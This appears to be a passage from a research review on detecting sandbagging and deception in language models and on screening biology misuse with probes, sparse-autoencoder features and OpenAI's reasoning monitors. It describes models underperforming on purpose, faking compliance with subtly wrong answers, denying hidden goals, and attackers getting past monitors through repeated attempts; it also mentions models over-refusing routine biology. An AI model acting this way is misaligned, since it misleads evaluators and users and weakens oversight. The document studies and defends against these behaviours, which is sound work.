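Further training worked best. For each test, the blue team took one correct answer written by a stronger Claude model and repeatedly trained the suspected model on it. Cedar then scored higher than it did with the password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises during the game, but did so afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the gain from training overstated how much Oak had been hiding. Baobab, which was hiding nothing,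 gained 10 points on the science questions, and the blue team continued to accuse it of hiding ability.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using this kind of training to remove sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. This suits testers who want to know the most a model can do. The training can correct both deception and ordinary failure to show an ability, so they don't have to decide which one caused a low score.

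The method suits biology less well because it requires a correct answer to demonstrate, and the tests that matter most for CB-2 require long, open-ended plans that even experts struggle to mark. Training on easier questions may not help, since training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking score. Testers also need permission to train the model, and the game's first round was meant to represent testers without it.

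### Answers that only sound dangerous

In the auditing game, the models did badly on tests that were mostly harmless. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models, instead of refusing harmful requests, give answers that sound harmful but contain subtle errors or would be harmless in practice. The deception is aimed at the user, but a tester who sends the same request gets the same false answer.

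The researchers gave more than 80 models harmful requests and three options: pretend to comply, refuse, or really comply. Many leading models preferred to pretend, according to Papernotes' *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, a detailed summary of the study. The preference varied widely even within one family. xAI's Grok 3 rarely chose to pretend, while Grok 4 and Grok 3 mini often did. The researchers found that the difference was not explained by the type of training, the use of reasoning or a general tendency to lie. More capable models wrote more convincing fake answers, but they were not clearly more willing to write them (the correlation was 0.21 across 41 models, which could be due to chance).

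The researchers then told models outright to write fake answers and ran the results through eight automated judges. These are the classifiers and language models that safety researchers use to decide whether an attack on a model's safeguards has succeeded. All eight classified fake answers as harmful. LlamaGuard seemed to do better than the rest, but only because it misses a lot of harmful text in general.

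Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, measured how often automated judges mistake fake answers for successful attacks. They tested the judges, all running on the same Google model, on 154 fake answers from the study's data. A plain language model accepted 57.8% of the fakes, or 57.1% when it could search the web. A method called JADES accepted 79.2%, or 81.8% with an added fact-check. StrongREJECT, a widely used judge designed to score how useful an answer would be, accepted 95.5%. Wu and colleagues' own method, which checks each step of an answer against outside sources, still accepted 42.2%.

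Nobody checked whether each of the 154 answers was wrong. The models had chosen to write false answers, but some may have given correct information by mistake. A judge that accepted those answers was right, so the true error rates could be lower. But a second experiment suggests that the judges' weakness is real. Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps in 137 ordinary how-to guides so that the procedures could no longer work. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had accepted in their original order.

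Panfilov and colleagues report that probes on the models' activations reliably detected the dishonesty that the judges missed. According to Papernotes, the probes flagged 99.6% to 100% of the fake answers and 0.5% to 4.8% of answers to ordinary requests for three open models with 32 billion parameters each (QwQ, Qwen3 and Nemotron).

Those numbers are less impressive than they look, because fake answers about weapons differ from ordinary answers in subject as well as honesty. A probe could score well just by reacting to alarming topics. Schwarz's broadly trained probes had the same problem. A biology tester needs a probe that distinguishes a false answer to a dangerous question from a true answer to the same question.

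Panfilov and colleagues tested something close to this. They rewrote maths problems to give them harmful themes, so anyone could check whether an answer was right. If a model could solve the plain version of a problem but got the harmful version wrong, the error was probably deliberate. Separating these errors from correct answers was much harder. The scores are F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right and reaches 1 when both are perfect. The probes scored above 0.75 on the larger models but failed on small ones. Their reported average was 0.49, about the same as the 0.47 GPT-5 scored by reading the models' written reasoning.

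On the fairer test, probes did about as well as reading the reasoning and took far less compute. Reading the reasoning worked because the models often wrote that they meant to deceive, which a model may not always do. There is also evidence that the probes detected something that affects the models' behaviour. Shifting the activations one way along the direction that the probe measured reduced the share of deliberately wrong answers to 5%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 96%.

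### How fake answers distort both kinds of test

People who test safeguards count how often an attack produces a harmful answer. Suppose that 100 attempts produce 20 usable answers, 40 fakes and 40 refusals. A judge that accepts every usable answer and 58% of the fakes will report about 43 successes, more than twice the true number. Now suppose that an update to the model turns all the fakes into usable answers. The number of usable answers triples, from 20 to 60, but the reported number rises only from 43 to 60. The developer would overestimate the danger before the update and underestimate how much the update increased it.

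Public benchmarks may already contain errors of this kind. Wu and colleagues rechecked samples of answers that others had labelled as successful attacks. On three of four benchmarks, their method rejected 22.1% to 51.0% of the sampled answers. Some of the rejected answers may be deliberate fakes and others just bad, but the method doesn't distinguish between the two.

When a model answers wrongly on purpose, the error in a capability assessment depends on who marks the answers. An expert who spots the mistake marks the answer wrong, so the model looks less able than it is. A judge who goes by how plausible the answer sounds credits the model with knowledge that the answer does not contain. In biology the first error is more dangerous, because it could leave a capable model with weak safeguards. It is also easy to make, because faked answers are harder to notice than refusals. When a version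 without safeguards answers every question, testers may reasonably think that they can now measure its ability, even if it has only switched from refusing to faking.

In the 2025 laboratory trial, models gave novices some wrong sequences. Nothing suggests these errors were deliberate, and gaps in the models' knowledge are enough to explain them. But a transcript containing a deliberate error could look much the same.

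Fake answers have the advantage of giving someone with bad intentions instructions that don't work. Papernotes reports that an automated attack on one model's safeguards settled on prompts that a judge scored as successes, while a probe classed 96% of the resulting answers as fakes. It also reports the researchers' warning that faking answers could spread to other subjects. That could be a serious problem in a field as dual-use as biology. A vaccine researcher whose question looks suspicious can see a refusal and complain about it, but may not notice a false answer.

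### Falsehoods that the transcript does not reveal

Neither experiment settled whether a probe can recognise a lie when nothing in the conversation gives it away. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this in *Telling FIBS*, a FAR.AI study from October. They trained probes on up to 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a falsehood that a careful reader could find, such as a model misreporting the result of a tool it had just used. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that a reader could find only by knowing more about the model.

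The test closest to sandbagging used multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers asked a model each question ten times, kept only the questions it answered the same way every time, and treated that answer as its real belief. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer, which the model sometimes followed. With the written reasoning removed, the best probes identified almost perfectly which answers went against the model's belief, except on the smallest models.

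In another test, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions. The probes separated false answers from true ones with an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. The research team had not trained or instructed the models to tell these lies, so they were more natural than most. But the team kept only answers that a judge had rated as extremely deceptive or fully truthful, and a practical screen would also have to handle the answers in between.

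The third test used eight versions of one open model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. The probe's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of them. An earlier study by Cooney, Africa and Irving had found probes ineffective in this setting, so the larger training set and more elaborate probes seem to have helped. However, the researchers did equally well by simply asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". The median AUC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The probes beat this method at catching agents that were secretly working on a forbidden task, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

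The probe clearly failed on only one model, the one trained to sandbag in maths. Its AUC there was 0.63, not far above guessing. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working properly and that the model did not really believe it had the goal when asked about it in the abstract. When the conversation included an example of the sandbagging, the AUC rose to 0.93. This could help testers, because a real test would leave the model's own poor answers in the conversation. But the experiment scored the model's denials of the goal rather than its wrong maths answers, so the result is only a hint that probes would work in a real assessment.

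A further experiment showed that a probe's success can depend on the setting in which a model is questioned. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, and to behave normally with users of the free version. When a business customer asked about the hidden goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%, but it caught only 2% of them when a free user asked. The same network produced both sets of denials, but with free users it may have had no active belief that it was hiding anything. If a tester questions a model in a setting where it behaves normally, a probe could fail to reveal that the model misbehaves elsewhere.

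Probes and similar detectors have also struggled with kinds of lie they were not trained on. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues in which results varied from model to model and carried over poorly between types of deception. Anthropic reported a similar result on its Alignment Science blog after training open models to say whether they had lied. These detectors reached an AUC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. The FIBS results suggest that much broader training data helps, and performance on one set of agent tasks was still improving when the data ran out.

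Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false. The probes may therefore miss a model that sandbags by leaving out an essential step or giving up early, since every sentence it writes may still be true. More data won't fix this limitation, which matters in biology. The red team in the auditing game chose hacking and noughts and crosses partly because a model can fail at either without saying anything false.

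### From built deceivers to ordinary models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained, instructed or pressured to deceive. There is little evidence that ordinary models sandbag of their own accord. AISI found none in its tests, but those covered only models released up to October 2025. Other researchers have reported apparent sandbagging by OpenAI's o3 and by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Why Did My Model Do That*, a forum post, attributes it almost entirely to confusion about what the user wanted. A reply strongly disputes this for o3, citing more thorough experiments that changed the consequences of a high score.

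The auditing game may have been harder than detecting sandbagging in real life in one respect. The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to plan when or how to do badly, and their written reasoning contained no such plan for the blue team to find. A model that sandbagged without being trained to would probably have to reason about it first, at least for now, and a monitor might be able to read that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues also think that probes might work better on a model that represented its own sandbagging more clearly.

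In another respect, the game was probably too easy. One correct answer was enough to undo the underperformance in Cedar and Oak, but a model with its own reasons to hide an ability might do well during the training and go back to sandbagging on other tasks. The results are also better evidence that a method can fail than that it will work. With only ten models across both games, one blue team and a single base model for both of the final sandbaggers, they can't be used to estimate how often any method would succeed.

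A similar doubt applies to strategic dishonesty. The researchers gave the models the option of pretending to comply, and in the tests of judges the models were following instructions. A probe might therefore have learned to detect the instruction to lie. Panfilov and colleagues checked this by training QwQ to give wrong answers to harmful maths problems without being told to, and according to Papernotes the probe could still detect the difference. That makes the instruction a less likely explanation, although the researchers had also trained this model to lie.

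In today's biology tests, accidental sandbagging seems the most likely kind. If Mythos 5.1 sometimes underperformed even without safeguards because of habits left over from safety training, it may not have planned to deceive or believed its answer was wrong. Its written reasoning would then show no sign of deception, and a deception probe might have nothing to detect. If testers have a correct answer, training the model on it could still bring out the ability, because that method does not depend on why the model did badly.

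## Anthropic's 2024 test of interpretable features as a bioweapons filter

Dangerous requests are easier to detect than deception that a model may be hiding, because developers can train a filter on examples of the prompts they want to stop. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team tested whether interpretable features could be used to recognise prompts about biological weapons better than an ordinary probe. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments described at a lab meeting. The larger of the two models they tested, Claude 3 Sonnet, is now several generations old, but researchers were still debating the question in 2026.

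### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single neurons are hard to interpret. Most respond to several unrelated things, apparently because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any one word. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the usual arithmetic. An encoder turns the activations *x* into a list of feature values *z*, and a decoder turns *z* back into an estimate *x̂* of the original. Training adjusts both to minimise

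*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction and ‖*z*‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the feature values. The constant λ sets the price of using features. Raising it leaves fewer of them active but makes the reconstruction rougher.

There are too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually show a language model some passages where a feature is active and some where it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. They can test a label by checking how well it predicts where the feature will be active. Some labels are still badly wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 but had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

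Anthropic's bioweapons test followed two earlier studies. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted features from a one-layer toy model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using. Some of those features were active on text about dangerous subjects, including biological weapons. Such features could conceivably serve as a filter, but one that is active on any discussion of weapons would also be active when a historian asks about them.

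### The bioweapons test

Bricken and colleagues fitted two classifiers at a model's middle layer, one to the raw activations and the other to the feature values. They trained both on synthetic prompts labelled harmful or harmless, then tested them on several other sets of prompts. Most of these were also synthetic, but the researchers called one "human". Another contained existing prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or converted into encoded text.

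Anthropic's researchers made the comparison on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3 Sonnet, whose autoencoder had a million features. They also trained the autoencoders on extra biology text so that they would learn finer distinctions in biology. This improved the feature classifier on every set except the human one.

A prompt contains many words, each with its own activations, but the classifier needs a single list. The researchers tried using only the activations at the end of the prompt, and also taking the highest value each feature reached anywhere in it. With the highest values, features matched or slightly beat raw activations on the synthetic sets. On the human set, the end of the prompt worked better, and raw activations did slightly better than features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues were not sure why, but suspected that taking the highest values gave the classifier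 more chances to learn quirks of the synthetic text, because it produced about 100 times as many active features per prompt. The result on the human set should count for more if that set is closer to the prompts a deployed filter would receive.

Features did best on the translated and encoded prompts, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations. This means the feature classifier would rank a random harmful prompt below a random harmless one about 4% of the time, compared with about 10% for the raw-activation classifier. In one example, rewriting a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia in heavy shorthand changed the raw-activation classifier's result, while the feature classifier still labeled it harmless. These results were the study's best evidence for features, but AUC averages over all possible thresholds, so it does not show how many dangerous prompts the filter would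 catch at the very low false-positive rate that a widely used product needs.

Another result suggests that the features were incomplete. The researchers trained a classifier on the residual, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and it performed about as well as a classifier trained on the features. This is possibly because the penalty on feature values makes them all slightly too small, which leaves traces of every feature in the residual. Where classifiers trained on features had performed worse than those trained on raw activations, adding the residual eliminated the difference.

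### A fault in the training data

Bricken and colleagues examined which features their classifier relied on and found that one of the strongest signs of harmlessness was a feature for the formatting of academic papers. In three of the synthetic sets, this feature was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts, and a strong majority of those were harmless. The classifier had learned a pattern that held in its training data but would fail elsewhere, since formatting has nothing to do with harm.

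Removing the feature and retraining the classifier lowered its scores on those three sets and made no difference on the human set, so some of its earlier success had come from the fault in the data. A further test with 300 harmful prompts confirmed that both classifiers had the weakness. Inspecting the classifier trained on raw activations would not have revealed it, because that classifier's weights apply to numbers that nobody can interpret. Test scores alone would not have revealed it either, because several of the test sets had the same fault.

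Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar experience the following year. One of its best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that its harmful prompts were all instructions, while its harmless prompts included questions.

### Plain probes do better

That team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, had tested whether features were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. These included harmless requests that look harmful and harmful requests disguised in ways that were absent from the training data. The researchers expected a classifier using a few well-chosen features to perform better on these prompts than a probe that could use everything in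 the activations, including accidental patterns.

Instead, the plain probe generalized better than the features, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single feature could fit the training set. Combinations of around 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

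A second measurement helps explain why. The team compared probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction with probes trained on the original activations. Using the reconstruction lowered AUC by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. This is a problem for misuse screening because people trying to get past a filter have a strong incentive to write prompts unlike those in its training data.

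The probe might not keep its near-perfect score on a harder test. Schwarz's broadly trained probes also did very well until they were tested on harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic. But the comparison still counts against features, because they did worse than the probe on a task that the activations clearly contained enough information to solve. After this and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders.

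Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison, using 113 classification tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to recognising basketball players. For each task they chose the method that did best on validation data, once from plain methods alone and once with feature probes included. Feature probes were chosen for 14 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average result on fresh data. Feature probes did not help on average when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other, and they did no better than plain probes when some labels were wrong.

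The researchers also tried to explain why Anthropic's result had been more favourable. When all methods read only the end of a text, feature probes won 2.2% of the time. When the feature probes could use their highest values from anywhere in the text, as in Anthropic's study, they won 19.6% of the time. When the researchers also let plain probes use the whole text by learning which words to weight most, the figure fell to 8.7%.

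Bricken and colleagues also took the highest values of the raw activations, which is a poor method because each activation means little on its own. Part of the advantage they reported for features could therefore come from a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this directly because they did not have the bioweapons data. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising results for features kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

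The researchers also found a reason to be cautious about the result on translated prompts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC dropped to 0.64 when they translated the phrase into French, because the feature was not active on the French words. Anthropic's biology features may have carried over better between languages, but developers can't assume that any given feature will.

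Plain probes can also expose bad data, as features can. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through a feature that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop. They then reached the same conclusion by running a plain probe over 2.8 million words and word fragments of ordinary text and looking at where it scored highest. Features still have a practical advantage here, since they break a classifier into many parts that a person can inspect separately, whereas a probe has only one direction.

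### The case for keeping features

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they all come from tasks in which the researcher already knows which concept to look for. A probe suits such tasks because it can use everything in the activations, while an autoencoder's reconstruction always loses some of that information. Features are more useful when the researcher does not know what to look for, as when studying which properties of a news headline attract readers. An unreliable feature does little damage there because researchers can check the concept it suggests directly against the texts, but in a filter each of its failures is a missed detection or a false alarm.

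This distinction fits the bioweapons study well. Recognising weapons requests was the known task, and features had at best a small and disputed advantage in it, whereas nobody had told the researchers to look for academic formatting. In biology, it would be sensible to use features to inspect the training data and a plain probe to screen the prompts.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised a different objection in a discussion of DeepMind's results. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better classifiers, so the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Marks suggested that a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for instance by removing those unrelated to harm. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that features should be useful for tasks people care about, and that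 detecting harmful intent is one. The reply is persuasive for misuse screening. But Marks's proposed test resembles what Anthropic did with the formatting feature, where human judgement found something the scores had not shown.

Newer work has not settled the matter. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that a small set of features made a strong classifier for toxic language in several languages, with no further training once the features were selected. Toxicity often shows in the wording, so it may be easier to recognise than the purpose of a technical question. *VFUSE* (2026) compares features with raw activations in models that design proteins. In one model, features improved AUC by 0.054 at a single layer and were neutral or worse at all the others.

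In a 2024 study by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, cited by Kantamneni and colleagues, adjusting the relevant features was less effective than simpler methods at making a model forget information about biological weapons.

In Anthropic's next public study of the problem, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained plain probes, without features, on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. Retraining only the main model's last layer worked better, slightly outperforming a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size.

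The researchers scored each method only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because ordinary AUC is unreliable at the low rates a product needs. They did not test the classifiers against direct attacks, so the results don't show how well the probes would withstand a determined attacker. More than one company has since put probes into production, while features have mostly remained a research tool.

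### How a model comes to refuse

A model can also refuse requests itself, without a separate filter, and researchers have used features to study part of how it does so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku that replaces the original neurons with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they traced how features contributed to one another and, eventually, to the first word of the answer. They then suppressed some of those features in the real model to see whether the answer changed as the trace predicted.

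In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for an advertisement that recommended cleaning with two household products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. The model will write an advertisement for either product alone, so it has to combine two harmless facts before it refuses. Across many harmful requests, the researchers found features for particular dangers, such as hidden entry points in software, that feed into more general features for harmful requests. Those general features lead to features that produce a refusal. The researchers think the model learns about particular dangers from its initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training as an assistant connects them to the general category of harmful requests.

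Across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features repeatedly influenced the refusal, and they fell loosely into several groups. A refusal is therefore probably more complicated than a single score passing a threshold. Autoencoders trained only on the initial kind of text contained very few refusal features, which may partly explain why DeepMind's features improved after further training on chats.

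The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Their substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly and does not explain what determines which earlier words the model draws on. The method also cannot explain why a feature stays inactive. In one case, the model began to answer a harmful request before refusing, and the trace could not show why it had not refused sooner. A biosecurity team would want to understand such missed refusals. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a problem this way would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

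The forum post *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a small example from biology. Gemma 2 2B, an open model, agreed to help with a request about a laboratory experiment, but refused when the researchers artificially raised the activation of a feature labelled "infectious disease". Vaccine researchers also study infectious disease, so such a link could explain why models refuse so much routine biology, though the experiment does not prove that the feature causes refusals in normal use.

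### Training a probe on a handful of real cases

Both of Anthropic's bioweapons studies used synthetic prompts for training, and the formatting fault shows why that is risky. Real examples would be better, but few people seek help with a biological weapon, and it takes an expert to confirm that a suspicious conversation is a real case. A developer is also likely to want a filter for a new kind of misuse after seeing it only once or twice. Harmless conversations are in almost unlimited supply.

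Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how to train a probe in this situation. They used spam emails and a benchmark of dishonest answers, but no biology data. They compared training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with training on a few positives and every negative they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table gives the average change in recall, at a false-positive rate of 1%, for the five best probes when they were trained on all the negatives.

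| Test | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives helped most when there were ten or fewer positives. But they made a probe trained on emails catch a smaller share of the spam in text messages. This is a serious concern for biology, where the next dangerous request may look quite different from the few a developer has already found.

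Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional positive examples. Doubling the number of examples this way raised recall by about 0.10, roughly as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the number by ten or twenty made the probes worse, particularly when there were very few real examples, apparently because the probes started to learn the style of the generated text. The formatting feature in Anthropic's data was a similar fault. A few real examples with a modest number of synthetic ones may therefore be safer than a very large synthetic set, although nobody has shown this for biology.

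Larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, which is encouraging for developers of the most capable models. But spam is a simple concept for a language model, and a false-positive rate of 1% is far too high for a biology screen that works alone. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, that rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms, twenty times as many as the screen described there. A probe trained on a handful of cases could still serve as an inexpensive first check if a slower, more careful check reviews whatever it flags.

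## OpenAI's monitors that reason about biology requests

OpenAI has used a slower, more careful check of this kind since April 2025, when it released the models o3 and o4-mini with a "safety-focused reasoning monitor". The monitor is a separate language model that reasons about a conversation, judges whether the content poses a biological or chemical risk, and can block the answer.

OpenAI added the monitor as a precaution. Under its risk policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had concluded that o3 and o4-mini were below this threshold, but several tests suggested that its models were close to it, and OpenAI expected one to cross it soon.

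### Which model is reasoning

The term "reasoning monitor" refers only to the monitor's own reasoning about whether a conversation is acceptable. o3 separately writes a chain of thought before it answers the user. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI does not say whether the monitor also reads that chain of thought.

The later cards suggest that it does not. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI says its monitoring system scans the user's messages, calls to external tools, and the model's final output. It does not list the chain of thought. For its 2026 models, OpenAI says only that the system scans messages in the conversation.

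OpenAI does have a monitor that reads the guarded model's reasoning, but it looks for "misalignment". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it reviews Astra's chain of thought and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by making destructive changes nobody requested. It might not flag a model that helps with a weapon at the user's request, because that model is following instructions.

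Reading the guarded model's reasoning might well improve misuse screening too. In tests that OpenAI added to the o3 card in April 2026, a monitor did substantially better when given o3's chain of thought than when given only its actions and final answers. But those tests were about the model's own behaviour, and the gain could be smaller for biology requests, where much of the evidence is already in the conversation.

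OpenAI (2025) also trains its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, which teaches them to reason explicitly through written safety rules before they answer. If o3, the guarded model, recognises that a request breaks the rules, it can refuse before the monitor has to block anything.

This training leaves gaps in biology. OpenAI tested its models on difficult prompts written by red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. o3 responded safely to 82.9% of them and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, to 92.1%. OpenAI did not publish results for the same models without deliberative alignment, so outsiders can't tell how much reasoning about the rules contributed. GPT-5 also received the safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues describe, which could explain some of its lead over o3.

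### What the 98.7% figure leaves out

OpenAI tested the first monitor on conversations from a red-teaming campaign. Over about 1,000 hours, the red-teamers flagged 309 unsafe conversations about biological risks. In a simulation, the monitor missed four of them, a recall of 98.7%.

Four misses are too few for a precise estimate. If the 309 conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 96.7% to 99.6%. They probably weren't, since a red-teamer who finds an approach that works is likely to reuse it, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

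OpenAI also gave no false-positive rate for this test. A monitor that blocked every conversation about biology would have had 100% recall, so recall alone does not show whether OpenAI's monitor could distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary research.

The test's most important omission, which OpenAI itself points out, is attackers who try something new after a block. The test couldn't include them because OpenAI simulated the blocking afterwards. If each attempt had the same 1.3% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success after 54 attempts. A real attacker might need fewer, since they could learn from each block what doesn't work.

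But an attacker who needs 54 attempts also leaves a record of blocked requests. Fifty from one person probably wouldn't look like misunderstandings, even if each one might on its own. OpenAI says it relies on additional human monitoring to deal with attackers who adapt. This is a sensible division of work, but the card contains no figures on how quickly or how often the human reviewers catch them.

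### A fast classifier and a slow monitor

Running a reasoning model on every message would be expensive, and most conversations have nothing to do with biology. OpenAI's later design therefore has two tiers. OpenAI used this design for ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as having High capability in biology, and then for GPT-5 Thinking and its smaller version.

1. A fast classifier decides whether the content is about biology. If it isn't, the check ends there.
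2. If it is, a reasoning monitor decides which category of biological content the model's answer belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it.

The system runs on all traffic to these models, at several points in each turn of a conversation. The monitor uses three main categories. Weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers substantial help for someone working with self-replicating biological agents, whether for a vaccine or a weapon. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work.

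A simple classifier can often recognise biology from its vocabulary. Telling the two dual-use categories apart is harder, because the boundary depends on how much practical help an answer gives, and two answers about the same virus can fall on different sides. That is a good reason to use a reasoning model for the second tier. Some legitimate research also falls on the blocked side, so OpenAI planned a less restricted version for vetted life-science organisations.

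OpenAI reports results for each tier in the GPT-5 card, using tests it had run for ChatGPT agent:

| Tier | Task in the test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | Separate biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate weaponization and high-risk dual use from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

For every 100 dangerous examples in its test, the monitor caught about 84 and also flagged about 46 acceptable ones. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision (the share of flags that are correct) to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible. A false alarm matters little in the first tier, since it only sends a harmless conversation to the monitor, but in the second tier it can deny someone an answer.

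OpenAI deliberately built the second test from hard cases, including successful attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and examples close to the boundary between high and low risk. The fall from 98.7% to 83.8% therefore does not mean that the monitor got worse. For the same reason, the precision figure does not show how many false alarms to expect in ordinary use. Predicting that number would require the false-positive rate on real traffic, which OpenAI does not give in the card.

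### How the figures combine

The system blocks a dangerous conversation only if the classifier recognises it as biology and the monitor then judges it to be dangerous. If *R*₁ is the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier passes on, and *R*₂ is the share of those that the monitor catches, the recall of the whole system is

*R* = *R*₁ × *R*₂ = 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804

On these figures, the two tiers together would catch about 80% of dangerous conversations, which is less than either tier's own recall.

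The calculation assumes that the monitor does as well on the conversations the classifier sends it as it did in its own test. The result would change little if the two tiers tended to miss the same conversations. Combined recall would be 83.8% if the monitor would have missed everything the classifier misses, and 79.8% if their misses never overlapped.

A bigger problem is that the two figures come from different tests. The classifier recognised 96.0% of biology conversations, but it could catch a smaller share of the dangerous ones, because people with dangerous requests may try to hide that they are asking about biology. The monitor's 83.8% comes from unusually hard examples, and the monitor may do better on typical ones. So 80% is a reasonable illustration of how the tiers combine, but a poor estimate of how the system performs in practice.

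The model's own refusals reduce the risk further, because a dangerous answer reaches the user only if the model gives one and the monitoring system then misses it. GPT-5 Thinking answered 7.9% of the red-teamers' difficult prompts unsafely. If the system missed 19.6% of those answers, users would receive dangerous answers to about 1.5% of the prompts.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal here, because a disguise that fools the model may fool the monitor for the same reason. The true share could be anywhere from zero to 7.9%. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers.

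Nineteen red-teamers with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours attacking the complete GPT-5 Thinking system and reported 46 possible ways past its safeguards. OpenAI judged that only three of the reports contained information of practical use for developing weapons, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. The UK's AISI found one attack that got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was fixing that weakness when it published the system card.

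OpenAI let AISI read the monitor's chain of thought, an advantage that ordinary attackers lack. A monitor that reasons in words helps testers because they may be able to read why it wrongly passed a conversation, whereas a probe gives them only a score.

### Users who keep trying

OpenAI accepts that some dangerous answers will get through. It expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over weeks or months, so it worries less about a single missed answer than about a method that works repeatedly. If the system missed one dangerous request in five, a person who needed ten answers would be blocked about 40 times while getting them. In a public red-teaming contest on GPT-5 Thinking, the system blocked participants once every four messages on average.

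OpenAI therefore also looks at accounts. Automated systems scan conversations for possible violations, and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, help decide which users to ban. OpenAI tries to stop banned users from returning under other accounts, and may inform the police in extreme cases. With GPT-5.6, it also described milder responses, such as extra monitoring, stricter blocking, or suggesting that the user apply for trusted access.

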